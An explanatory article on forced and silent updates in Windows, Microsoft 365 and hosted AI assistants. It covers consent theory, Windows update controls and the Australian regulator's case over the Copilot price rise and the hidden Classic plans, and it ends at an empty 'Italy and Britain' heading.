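# Forced updates in subscription software and AI assistants: what users agree to when a product changes

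## Buying a version, subscribing to a service, and agreeing to a change

A forced update is a change to a software product that people cannot refuse if they want to keep using it. Companies force updates to operating systems, office programs and phone apps, and in recent years they have done the same with AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An AI assistant consists of a model, which is the trained network that produces the text, and the software around it. The company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it without asking users.

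Microsoft's customers encountered a similar arrangement earlier, in Office and Windows. Microsoft still sells Office both as a one-time purchase and as a subscription, so it is fairly easy to see what a customer gives up by moving from one to the other.

### Keeping the old version as a way of saying no

Office 2024 is the successor to the boxed editions that shops once sold on discs. The buyer pays once and gets Word, Excel and PowerPoint for one computer. Microsoft provides security updates but does not add new features. It offers no upgrade price, so anyone who wants the next major release pays for it in full.

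Selling software this way ties new functions to a new purchase. Customers who dislike the next edition can refuse it simply by not buying it, and the old program will still open their old files. They have to accept or reject the whole edition, and refusing becomes harder to sustain once the company stops repairing the old one. Still, they have several years in which to choose when to upgrade.

Windows used to follow a similar schedule, with a new release every three to five years. Microsoft's *Quick guide to Windows as a service* describes the replacement, which has two types of update. Feature updates add functions once a year. Quality updates, typically released on the second Tuesday of each month, contain security and other fixes, and each one includes all previous fixes.

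The best argument for installing updates automatically applies to security patches. *User-Centric IT Security* (2015) explains that software companies began applying these patches automatically because many people are slow to do it themselves. As a result, users can neither decline a patch nor choose when to install it, even on a slow connection or just before a presentation. The need for prompt security patches does not justify installing new functions automatically. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) quotes a similar distinction from European data-protection advisers, who held that security updates may skip consent only if they are packaged separately and do not change the software's functions.

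When feature updates arrive by default, users no longer get to decide whether to take each one. The company is also under less pressure, because it no longer has to persuade existing customers that the new version is worth paying for. Users do seem to want the choice. According to the research gathered in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), they often avoid updates they expect to disrupt their work or remove something they like, and many turn off automatic updates after a bad experience.

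### A licence paid for once, and a subscription

Paying once does not guarantee that a product stays the same. In the licence terms for Windows, Microsoft (2024) calls the software "licensed, not sold" and lets the customer run one copy on a device and keep one backup. By accepting the terms or using Windows, the customer also agrees to automatic updates "without any additional notice". The customer has a right to return to an earlier version only on devices that came with a Professional edition, and only while Microsoft supports the earlier version. Neither Microsoft nor the device's maker has to supply that version.

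A subscriber pays by the month or year for whatever the company currently offers. With Microsoft 365, this always includes the latest features of the Office programs. The programs are installed on the subscriber's machine and work offline, but they lose functions if the machine does not connect to the internet at least once a month. Microsoft also requires Office 2024, the one-time purchase, to reactivate from time to time, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

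A paid ChatGPT plan is a looser kind of subscription, since the customer buys a plan and not a particular model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began bringing a new model, GPT-6 Sol, to the chats of Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers on 7 October 2026, and the plans kept their names. Subscribers can stop paying, which gives them an advantage over people who paid once. But they then give up the current product along with the change they disliked, whereas the owner of an old Office edition gives up only the new functions.

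### What consent to a change requires

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of consent most fully for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something, under a certain description. The description matters for software too, because someone who has agreed to "improvements" has not obviously agreed to the removal of a feature that the company considers clutter.

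Consent has to be informed, and disclosure doesn't guarantee that people understand what they are agreeing to. A form can disclose every risk and be so long that nobody takes it in. Some experiences can't be properly understood in advance, however good the explanation. A note that an assistant will sound "more natural" may pose a mild version of this problem, because users find out what it means by talking to the assistant.

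Consent also has to be voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, and few software updates involve such a threat. A closer parallel is the "no choice" situation, in which a person accepts an offer because they have no decent alternative. Whether this invalidates consent is disputed. A patient whose only life-saving drug is unpleasant can surely still agree to take it. One answer is that consent fails only where the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. This matters for updates because the company that offers the new version usually also withdraws the old one.

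People must also be able to change their minds. A participant can leave a medical trial at any point, and some writers hold that nobody can give up the right to withdraw consent to an intrusion on the body. The equivalents for software are going back to the earlier version or leaving with one's files and work intact.

Two weaker forms of consent are common in software. One is general consent given in advance, which bioethicists call carte blanche. They usually disapprove of it and prefer consent to specific acts, though they grant that consent can only be so specific. The Windows clause on updates comes close to this. The other is opt-out consent, where silence counts as agreement. Critics call it a fiction, while its defenders' case depends on opting out being easy.

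Medical standards would be absurd for a button that has moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself treats the requirement as a matter of degree: a routine blood draw needs little ceremony, and the need for robust consent grows with the risk, the impact and the conflicts of interest of whoever is acting. By the same reasoning, a new toolbar calls for less than a change in an assistant that someone consults about their health. The underlying conditions still carry over, and they give four questions to ask of any change to a product:

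1. Was the user told beforehand?
2. Could the company describe the change well enough for the user to know what they were agreeing to?
3. Could the user refuse or delay it, and still have a product worth using?
4. Could the user go back afterwards, or leave without losing their work?

### Forced updates and silent updates

An update can be forced, silent, both or neither. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A forced update is not necessarily silent, since it may come with months of warning.

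| | The user can refuse | The user cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A phone asks whether to install the new system tonight, and its owner taps "not now". | A bank writes that its app will have a new layout from 1 March. This update is forced. |
| **Not announced** | A photo app starts grouping pictures by face, and a switch in the settings turns this off. This update is silent. | A music service changes how it picks the next song and tells nobody. This update is forced and silent. |

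The photo app's switch helps only people who notice that something has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* points out that an update to an AI model whose workings users cannot see may give them no clear sign of a change. So a silent update that people could in theory refuse often works like a forced one.

A company can also disclose a change publicly without telling users beforehand. Many entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are dated the day a change began to reach users. Those changes were not silent, but the notes gave users no advance warning. When scoring companies' disclosure practices, Abraham and Bucknall apply a stricter test and count a change as silent unless the provider links it to a named version and a date.

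### The parts of an AI assistant that can change

An office program changes when its maker ships new code. An AI assistant has more components, and the company can change most of them without changing the name users see.

- The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company can train the model further, replace it with a smaller one taught to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights less precisely to save computing power (quantization).
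- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, and Anthropic revises it periodically. OpenAI used a system prompt update in January 2026 to make its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational.
- Safety classifiers are separate programs that check messages or answers for forbidden or dangerous content. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which by default puts a content filter around OpenAI's GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own service for developers lacks. The same model therefore behaves differently in the two places.
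- Routing is the automatic choice, by the provider's software, of which model answers a message. Until September 2026 ChatGPT could move Plus and Pro users from a fast model to a slower, reasoning one without their asking. OpenAI then ended this for those plans, except for switches made for safety.
- Tools are the things a model can use besides text, such as web search. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models. Paying users could keep it for a while by choosing older models.
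- The amount of reasoning is how long the model may work on a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from Instant to Extra High, that all run on GPT-6 Sol. The company can also move the levels themselves: in January and February 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking.

It can be hard for users to tell which part of an AI assistant has changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised answers that were easier to read and less crowded with bullet points. Either new weights or new instructions could produce that result.

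Developers, who build products on a model, can specify what they want more exactly because they request a model by name through an interface for programs (an API). A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name. An alias is a name that stays the same while the company changes the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall traced the release notes of the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that it kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

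A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", from the next generation, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls "chat-latest" a snapshot, although that name is designed to point to whatever model is newest. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but warns that changes to other parts of the system, such as the router, the safety classifiers or the software that selects the model's words, can slightly alter the model's behaviour.

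Users of the chat product mostly choose among labels. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive, so the label is effectively an alias.

### Why a hosted model leaves no old copy behind

Someone who runs Office 2024 has the program on their own disk, and that copy is still there if Microsoft releases an edition they dislike. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on the provider's computers. The user's browser or app sends it a message over the internet and gets back only text, so the user has no copy of the model to back up or reinstall. Declining to update the app does not keep the old model either, because the old app will send messages to the new model.

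Users do keep the record of their past conversations, but those conversations continue with a different model. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on the successor models.

An open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, is the closest equivalent to a boxed edition. In August 2025, OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people who want to run and customise a model on their own equipment. Anyone who downloads one can keep it unchanged for as long as they have a machine that runs it, but the download doesn't include the rest of ChatGPT.

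## Windows 10 and 11: feature updates installed by default

Windows runs on the customer's own computer, so people could keep using the version they had bought, and many did. According to Neowin's *Windows 11 is getting much-needed Windows Update improvements* (2026), Windows 8.1 was the last version to give people nearly full control over updates, which they could turn off in the Control Panel. Microsoft left that option out of Windows 10, released in July 2015.

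In January 2015, Terry Myerson, who then ran Microsoft's Windows business, promised people with Windows 7 or 8.1 a free upgrade to Windows 10 if they took it within a year of its launch (Myerson, 2015, *Delivering Windows as a Service and a Free Upgrade to Windows 10*). Microsoft would then keep the device up to date for its supported lifetime at no further cost, and would deliver new features when they were ready instead of saving them for the next major release.

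Microsoft calls this "Windows as a service", but it isn't a subscription, because nobody has to keep paying. Customers gained features they would once have had to buy, but they could no longer stay with a version they liked by doing nothing.

Microsoft says in its *Overview of Windows as a service* that releases every few years changed so much at once that organisations had to retrain their staff, and that everyone waited a long time for new functions. It argues that smaller, more frequent changes would be easier to absorb. That is plausible for an IT department that plans for them, but less obvious for someone at home, who may prefer one big adjustment every four years to smaller ones whose timing somebody else chooses.

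### How an update reaches the machine

At first Microsoft released feature updates about twice a year. It now releases one a year and names it after the year and half-year of its release, so 26H2 is the version from the second half of 2026.

The monthly quality updates come in between. Microsoft used to issue these as separate patches, and many organisations installed the essential security patches but only some of the others. Their machines therefore varied widely and didn't match the ones on which Microsoft had tested its patches. Microsoft now issues a single cumulative package each month, so customers can't take the security fixes without the rest. This matters more because, by Microsoft's definition, quality updates can add functions from time to time as well as make repairs.

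The July 2026 package, for example, combined security fixes with new features, according to Microsoft's release note, *July 14, 2026—KB5101650 (OS Builds 26200.8875 and 26100.8875)* (2026). It also repaired a fault from the June security update that had stopped some programs from opening Office documents, and it updated four AI components, including one for image search. A networking change could stop certain older programs from working. Users could also no longer set up a picture password, which is a way of signing in by drawing on a photograph. Those who already had one could keep it, but couldn't set it up again if they removed it.

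Microsoft cited security as its reason for ending picture passwords, but it did not add the change to the release note until 5 August, three weeks after the package began installing automatically. Anyone who read the note in July would have had no warning.

Monthly packages have also changed what the annual feature update does. Versions 24H2 and 25H2 of Windows 11 have identical system files. Microsoft's *KB5054156* explains that a monthly update delivered the new functions of 25H2 to 24H2 machines, where they stayed dormant until a small "master switch" package turned them on. Version 26H2 works the same way. According to Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11, version 26H2 to the Release Preview Channel* (2026), many of its functions were already familiar before its release because monthly updates had gradually introduced them. So people who refuse the annual update still receive much of what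 it contains through monthly updates.

Microsoft says that in a gradual rollout, features reach devices in phases. The features a person has therefore depend partly on their machine. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Rolling Out Windows 11 Version 26H2*, dated the start of that version's release to 29 September. At first, people had to ask for it. Huculak (2026) reported in *Microsoft expands automatic Windows 11 26H2 delivery through Windows Update* that on 18 November Microsoft began delivering it automatically to computers with 24H2 or 25H2 that no IT department manages.

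Releasing an update in stages lets Microsoft find faults before they reach everyone. Microsoft can also switch off a single faulty change after releasing it, as it did when the May 2026 security update failed to install on some machines short of space on one part of the disk. According to Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 known issues and notifications*, consumer devices received the correction automatically, while IT departments could apply it themselves through a policy setting. Home users benefit from this system, but they can't use it to turn off a change they dislike.

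End-of-support dates make any refusal temporary. Home and Pro editions of 24H2 stopped receiving updates on 13 October 2026. For 26H2, Windows Report's *Windows 11 26H2 Confirmed as Microsoft Prepares Enablement Update* gives support periods of 24 months for Home and Pro and 36 months for Enterprise and Education. After support ends, a computer still works, but Microsoft no longer fixes newly discovered security holes in that version of Windows.

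### What each edition could refuse

Microsoft sells Windows in several editions, and the right to delay an update has always depended on which one a person has.

| Edition | Feature updates | New functions in monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Home | No deferral in 2015; pauses since 2019 | The owner can delay them only by pausing security fixes too |
| Pro, without an IT department | Deferral from the start; policy settings can block a new version for a time | As for Home |
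| Pro, Enterprise or Education, managed by an IT department | Administrators can defer them for up to 365 days or withhold approval | Microsoft leaves some disruptive ones off by default |
| Enterprise LTSC | None through Windows Update; the organisation decides whether to install each new release | The machine gets quality updates only, and administrators can defer them |

Home users had the least control and received new versions first, so critics called them Microsoft's guinea pigs. Businesses with Pro or Enterprise could delay new versions and see what went wrong on other people's computers first. But the settings in Windows Update for Business, one of the main tools for delaying updates, took effect only if the computer sent Microsoft at least a basic level of diagnostic data.

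Microsoft intends the Long-Term Servicing Channel (LTSC) edition of Windows for machines that do one important job, such as cash machines and the computers that control medical equipment. These machines receive security and other fixes but not the usual feature updates. Microsoft releases a new LTSC version every two to three years, which organisations can skip. It lists support of up to ten years. The edition lacks the Edge browser, the app store and several other programs, and Microsoft advises against using it on ordinary office computers. LTSC shows that Microsoft can keep a version of Windows secure for years without adding features to it.

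Businesses with managed computers have another protection, which matters more now that new functions come every month. Microsoft's *Temporary enterprise feature control* explains that the company turns off some new functions by default on these computers, typically because they would significantly affect users or require work from administrators. One was Copilot in Windows, an AI assistant that came with an update in September 2023. It stayed off on managed computers until the organisation installed the next feature update or chose to turn it on, and a separate setting could keep it off permanently.

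Microsoft's reason is that organisations need time to plan and prepare. A dentist with four laptops and no IT department surely needs that time too, as does someone who learned to use a computer late in life and knows where everything is.

### Upgrades that went wrong

The free upgrade to Windows 10 produced the first serious complaints. Microsoft reminded people with Windows 7 and 8.1 to upgrade more and more insistently. By May 2016, closing the reminder window with the red X in the corner did not cancel the upgrade Microsoft had scheduled. This was a weak form of opt-out consent, because people reasonably took the X to mean no and Microsoft treated it as agreement. Microsoft changed the window that summer.

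Teri Goldstein, a travel agent in California, sued Microsoft in small-claims court. Goldstein said that Windows 10 had tried to install itself without permission and had left a work computer slow and prone to crashing. The court awarded Goldstein $10,000. Microsoft denied wrongdoing but dropped its appeal in 2016. A small-claims award sets no precedent, but this one gives an estimate of what an unwanted upgrade can cost someone who works from one computer.

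In March 2018 some computers upgraded to a new version of Windows 10 although their owners had set them to wait. gHacks' *Forced Windows 10 version 1709 upgrades that bypass Windows Update* quotes Microsoft's admission that it had wrongly sent an upgrade notification to some machines with a deferral period. Microsoft corrected the fault on 8 March and told those who had upgraded that they could go back within ten days, but this worked only if they hadn't deleted the old installation files. The upgrade also reportedly reached machines whose owners had turned off Windows Update, which Microsoft's admission doesn't cover. The fault it did admit shows that users can rely on a deferral setting only if the update software follows it.

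The October 2018 update did worse damage. Microsoft released version 1809 on 2 October and withdrew it within days, after some people found that files had disappeared from folders such as Documents and Pictures. Many of them had moved these folders to a new location but left some files in the old one, and the update deleted those files. Microsoft released a corrected version in November and said that users had reported lost files in about one in ten thousand installations. It had not yet begun to install 1809 automatically, so most people who lost files had clicked "Check for updates". The episode is therefore better evidence about the quality of the updates than about compulsion. But it gave people a good reason to want to delay updates, and returning to the earlier version of Windows does not restore deleted files.

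In April 2019, Mike Fortin, a Microsoft vice president, acknowledged that updates could be disruptive and that users wanted more say over when they happened. The version released that May let users pause both feature updates and monthly updates (Microsoft, *Windows 10 Tip*, 2019). Home edition users could do this for the first time. Users could also put off a new feature update for as long as their existing version was supported.

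This was a reversal on timing, but Microsoft still insisted on an upgrade once support was about to end. According to Infopackets' *Windows 10 to Get Forced Feature Updates*, in November 2020 Microsoft began trying to upgrade computers with version 1903, which would lose its security patches on 8 December, even if the owner had turned off automatic updates. Pro users could block the upgrade through a policy setting, but Home users had to edit the registry, the database that holds Windows' internal settings, and risk damaging something. One estimate at the time put 1903 on about a fifth of all Windows 10 computers.

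### Pausing updates in 2026

Until 2026, ordinary PC users could not officially pause updates for more than 35 days. In March of that year, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, promised in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) that people would be able to pause them "for as long as you need". Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) gave the details in April. Its author had read more than 7,600 comments, in which users repeatedly complained about updates coming at bad moments and about having too little control over them.

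In response, Microsoft let people skip updates while setting up a new computer, restart or shut down at any time without installing one, and renew a pause as often as they liked. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11* described the renewable pause as the first official indefinite pause for everyday users since 2015. Microsoft released it first to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions, and then in the general monthly update of 14 July, as Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (2026) reported. Some owners may have waited longer. At the end of July, Davuluri wrote in Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) that many of the year's improvements would reach ordinary PCs more broadly from the autumn.

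According to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*, users can pause updates for up to 35 days. An extension runs for up to 35 days from the day the user makes it, so users cannot build up extra time in advance. If the user does nothing, updates resume when the pause ends. A user who wants to avoid updates for a year must therefore renew the pause about ten times.

Windows feature updates no longer quite meet the definition of a forced update, because a determined owner can keep refusing them and still use the computer. But pausing updates also stops security fixes, since Microsoft's pause control has no option to stop only new functions. *Vous ne voulez pas de Windows 11 26H2 ?* (Claessens, 2026) pointed French readers to several settings, including some in the registry, that can delay or block 26H2 without giving up security fixes. These settings are a decent alternative to pausing for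 people who are comfortable editing the registry, but they don't keep out functions that arrive in the monthly packages, and the fixes last only as long as the older version has support.

Accounts differ slightly on how compulsory 26H2 is. Huculak calls it "no longer optional" for regular users, but adds that an update delivered automatically does not necessarily install immediately, and points to ways to uninstall it. For 25H2, Microsoft told owners of unmanaged PCs that they could postpone the update or choose when to restart. So the update is installed by default, but people can postpone it for a while and can usually remove it if they act soon after installing it.

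### Does the security argument cover new functions?

The case for automatic updates rests largely on the risk that an owner who declines a patch creates for other people. Malware on one machine can spread to others, send spam or help attack a third party. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect machines that still lacked the patch, locked their files for ransom and disrupted hospitals across England.

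Waiting also becomes more dangerous once a patch is out, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Most people who put off a patch haven't considered this. Where delay endangers others and the person delaying gains little from it, installing the patch by default seems right, and the owner's consent can't be the only consideration. OpenAI has since made its own safety argument for sometimes overriding a user's choice of model.

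Supporting older versions also costs money, because engineers have to adapt each repair to every version still in use and test it there, which leaves less time to find the next flaw. Some protections are part of a newer design, and a company can't easily add them to an older one. Microsoft made a similar claim in 2018, when it told users of two older versions of Windows 10 that only the latest version protected them from the latest threats. Microsoft still supported both older versions at the time, and gHacks fairly asked what that support was worth if the claim was true.

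This is a good argument for a strong default for security fixes, but a weaker one for compulsion, because patches can also do harm. The April 2026 security update made some Windows 11 machines restart repeatedly. *Windows 11 lets you pause updates indefinitely, ends forced restarts for Insiders* (Linington, 2026) noted that people whose computers still started normally were being advised to pause updates while Microsoft investigated. Microsoft now lets people renew a pause indefinitely. It evidently thinks that a safe default, plus the nuisance of renewing, will keep enough machines patched.

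The argument does not extend to most new functions. A redesigned search box or an AI feature does nothing to protect anyone else's computer, and its code may contain new flaws. Microsoft could send these functions switched off, even if it argues that it has to send everything together to avoid bringing back the old variety of half-patched machines. It already delivers functions in a dormant state and leaves some of them off for managed businesses. Testing Windows with the functions on and off would be extra work, but Microsoft has to do much of that testing for its business customers anyway.

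Upgrades to a new version are a harder case. When 26H2 began to install automatically in November 2026, Home and Pro machines with 24H2 had been without security fixes for five weeks, and moving them to a supported version protected their owners and everyone else. But 25H2 had come out in September 2025 with two years of support for Home and Pro, so machines with that version would have received fixes until the autumn of 2027. Microsoft had little security reason to move them a year early.

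Even for 24H2, Microsoft had created part of the urgency itself. Enterprise and Education customers on the same version will get security fixes until 12 October 2027, and the July update covered every edition of both 24H2 and 25H2. Microsoft is therefore still writing fixes for 24H2 but has decided not to give them to Home and Pro users. It may have commercial reasons, since large organisations pay for longer support, but the cost of writing the fixes can't be the main one. The update to 26H2 is small, though. It takes one restart and brings few unfamiliar features, so Huculak considers the automatic rollout reasonable.

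Combining new features with fixes may also make computers less secure, because people who turn off automatic updates after a bad experience miss the security patches too. Several readers who commented on the March 2018 upgrades said they used scripts and firewalls to block Microsoft's updates entirely. These readers are not typical Windows users, but a company that wants everyone to accept security patches has good reason not to make people distrust its updates.

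Some changes are hard to classify as either security changes or feature changes. To improve security, Microsoft stopped people from setting up new picture passwords, but anyone who wanted one lost a feature. The networking change in the same package removed a risk but could break programs that people relied on. If only security changes could install without permission, somebody would have to decide which changes counted, and a company that wanted to retire an unpopular feature would be tempted to call its removal a security measure.

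## Office: from boxed editions to a subscription that gained Copilot

Owners of Windows 10 and 11 paid nothing extra for features added in updates, but Office subscribers pay every month or year, so Microsoft can change the price along with the product. In October 2024 it began adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to its household Office plans and raised their price from the next renewal. Existing customers could keep a plan without Copilot at the old price. Regulators in Australia, Italy and Britain have since questioned whether Microsoft explained the change and the alternatives clearly enough.

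### The subscription and its update channels

Microsoft has sold Office to consumers by subscription since 2013, at first under the name Office 365. The Personal plan covers one person and the Family plan up to six. Both include the main Office programs and a terabyte of online storage for each person. Microsoft later added security software and a video editor, among other things, but didn't raise the US price for about twelve years. By January 2025 it had 84 million consumer subscribers.

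Microsoft supports one-time-purchase editions of Office for a limited period. Support ends on 13 October 2026 for Office 2021 and on 9 October 2029 for Office 2024, so a person who buys Office 2024 in December 2026 can expect less than three years of fixes. Microsoft tells subscribers who want to switch to Office 2024 to turn off recurring billing, wait for the subscription to expire and then buy the program. They lose the online storage that came with the subscription, so anyone with a lot of files there must move them elsewhere.

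Business subscribers have more control over timing. Their IT departments can choose an update channel, which determines how often the Office programs get new features. The Current Channel delivers features as soon as Microsoft considers them ready. The Monthly Enterprise Channel delivers them once a month on a fixed day, and the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel only in January and July. All three deliver security fixes every month, so an organisation on the slowest channel can put off a new feature for months and still get those fixes. Home subscribers get the Current Channel. They can turn updates off, but then they miss the security fixes too.

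Microsoft can also keep supplying fixes without adding features. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Apps to Drop Support for Feature Updates on Windows 10*, it planned to stop adding features to the Office programs on Windows 10 in August 2026 for home subscribers, and on 13 October for businesses on the Monthly Enterprise Channel. Security updates continue until October 2028. For about two years, these subscribers get a program that changes only through fixes, which is what many people wanted from Windows. They get it only because they stayed on an old version of Windows, and they still pay for a subscription whose main attraction is supposed to be new features.

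### How Copilot reached the household plans

In January 2024 Microsoft launched Copilot Pro, a separate paid plan for using Copilot in Office programs. For most of that year, households could choose whether to buy Copilot. On 31 October Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. It extended the change to most other countries on 16 January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

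Copilot can draft or summarise a document in Word, suggest formulas in Excel and build slides in PowerPoint. The plans include a monthly allowance of "AI credits" for using it. In a Family plan, which covers up to six people, only the subscription owner can use Copilot.

The change applied only to household plans. Microsoft continued to sell Microsoft 365 Copilot to organisations as a separate product, so they could decide whether to buy the assistant, much as businesses with managed computers could decide whether to turn on Copilot in Windows.

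Household subscribers got Copilot automatically when their Office programs updated to the latest version, and Microsoft didn't charge them the new price until their next renewal. Microsoft noted that some annual subscriptions would not renew until January 2026, so some people had Copilot for almost a year before they paid for it. This was fair to customers who had paid in advance, but the delay may have made it harder for people to connect the higher price with Copilot.

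Personal Classic and Family Classic were Microsoft's names for the plans without Copilot. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) gives the Australian prices. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) gives the British prices for Personal, and GRC Report's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft Over Copilot Subscription Changes* gives those for Family.

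| Annual plan | Classic, without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Personal | A$109 | A$159 | 45% |
| Australia, Family | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Britain, Personal | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |
| Britain, Family | £79.99 | £104.99 | 31% |

In the United States both plans went up by $3 a month. In October 2024 Microsoft said the increase reflected the value added "over the past decade" and would pay for future innovations, but did not present it as the price of Copilot. This is partly reasonable, since few products keep the same price for ten years. But the Classic plans kept the old price, so anyone who knew about them could see what the extra money bought. In Australia, a Personal subscriber paid an extra A$50 a year for Copilot and whatever new functions followed.

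From January 2025, subscribers could also turn Copilot off in programs such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but doing so didn't lower the price.

### What an Australian subscriber saw

The ACCC illustrates the sequence with a customer who bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024 and left automatic renewal on. On 31 October Microsoft announced the change in a blog post, which few Office subscribers would have had reason to read. On 9 January 2025 it emailed the customer to say that it was adding AI features to the plan and that the price would rise to A$159 on 19 April. The email linked to information about managing the subscription, "including how to cancel".

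Microsoft sent a second email on 13 April, saying it would charge A$159 unless the customer cancelled at least two days before the renewal date. That left about four days to cancel. The customer did nothing, and on 19 April Microsoft renewed the subscription at the higher price.

Microsoft gave this customer a hundred days' notice of the new price, more than the minimum of 30 it promises, but neither email mentioned Classic, the old plan at the old price. To find it, the customer had to sign in to their Microsoft account, open the subscriptions page, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Someone who wanted to keep Word and Excel had good reason not to start cancelling.

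Some subscribers started to cancel anyway. Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says* reports that Australians annoyed by the increase told each other they could reach the Classic plans this way. In Britain, the consumer group Which? published its own advice in *How to avoid Microsoft 365 price rises*. The route had changed little by June 2026, when a volunteer on Microsoft's support forum answered the question *I don't require Copilot* (2026). The volunteer told the person asking to choose to cancel and then scroll down to the "hidden option".

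Microsoft offered Classic only to existing subscribers with recurring billing turned on. Those who had subscribed through Apple, Google or a shop had to ask that company whether it could switch them. Microsoft said the offer was for a limited time and warned that Classic might not receive new features. Office Watch later reported a cut-off for the Classic plans in Australia and New Zealand. As with old versions of Windows, users could refuse the change only for as long as Microsoft allowed.

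### The Australian case and Microsoft's apology

On 27 October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. It alleges that they misled about 2.7 million customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically. According to the ACCC, the blog post and the two emails gave these customers the false impression that they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately left out Classic to move more people onto the more expensive plans. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quotes the court filing, in which the ACCC argues that hiding Classic "minimised the number of consumers opting out".

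The allegation about motive is harder to prove than the omission. A company may show an offer only after customers click cancel to hide it from everyone else, or to keep customers who are about to leave. The screens would look the same in either case, so the ACCC would presumably need evidence of what people at Microsoft said and planned.

If all 2.7 million customers had annual plans and renewed them at the new price, they would pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. Many of them may have wanted Copilot and would have paid anyway, so this is not an estimate of the harm. The ACCC wants the court to penalise Microsoft and order it to compensate customers. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court cannot determine that benefit, 30 per cent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the period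 of the breach.

Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim in detail. Ten days after the suit began, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers and conceded that it could have explained the plan without AI more clearly to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription". It emailed them descriptions and prices of both plans, and offered a refund to anyone who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025. The refund covered the difference in price from the customer's first renewal after 30 November 2024. Microsoft made the same offer in New Zealand, where no regulator had sued it.

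The new email set out the choice clearly enough for customers to understand in a minute, and Microsoft could have sent much the same text a year earlier. The refund went only to people who gave up Copilot, so a customer who would have chosen Classic in April but had since come to rely on Copilot got nothing back. The offer also did not help anyone who had already cancelled because they believed there was no cheaper plan. The Australian law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the ACCC welcomed the refunds but said they were not part of a settlement and that it would continue to seek penalties.

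Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) describes the defence Microsoft has since filed. Microsoft accepts that the blog post and both emails left out Classic, so the main dispute is whether it had to mention the plan. It argues that a supply of new functions is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot was simply the latest. On this view, subscribers had agreed to such changes when they subscribed.

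That is a claim about general consent given in advance, and it's plausible for most of what Microsoft had added before. Few people would expect Microsoft to ask for separate permission before adding a video editor to their plan. The claim is less convincing for Copilot, which Microsoft had previously sold to households separately and which came with a price increase of up to 45 per cent. Maddocks also points out that the argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why the emails left out the cheaper plan.

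Microsoft's better argument is that Classic was a retention offer, like the discounts phone companies often give customers who call to leave, which nobody expects them to advertise to everyone else. Microsoft also says Classic was an inferior product, since it would not gain further AI functions and would eventually end. But a retention offer is normally a concession, whereas Classic gave customers the functions they already had at the price they already paid. For someone who didn't want Copilot, it was the obvious way to continue. Microsoft's defence is also hard to reconcile with its apology, which expressed regret for telling only the customers who were cancelling about Classic.

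Microsoft's defence also relies on the links in the emails and on what the company published in January 2025. Its blog post of 16 January mentioned the Classic plans in the last paragraph before the part on privacy, and a help page explained how to switch. But the ACCC's example customer had received the first email a week earlier, and the second email, in April, still didn't mention Classic. Microsoft also argues that its Australian subsidiary is only a reseller and is not responsible for messages its parent company wrote.

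Australian courts ask what overall impression a message would give an ordinary, reasonable consumer. The law firm Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with that test, because the emails appeared to set out the customer's choices but left one out. When Maddocks wrote this in July 2026, the court had made no finding on the allegations.

In *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*, Carolino (2026) reports that the court dismissed a claim against Microsoft by a man who had exchanged emails with the company about an idea for browser security. The decision, which made the news on 25 November 2026, is unrelated to the Office subscription plans.

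### Italy and Britain

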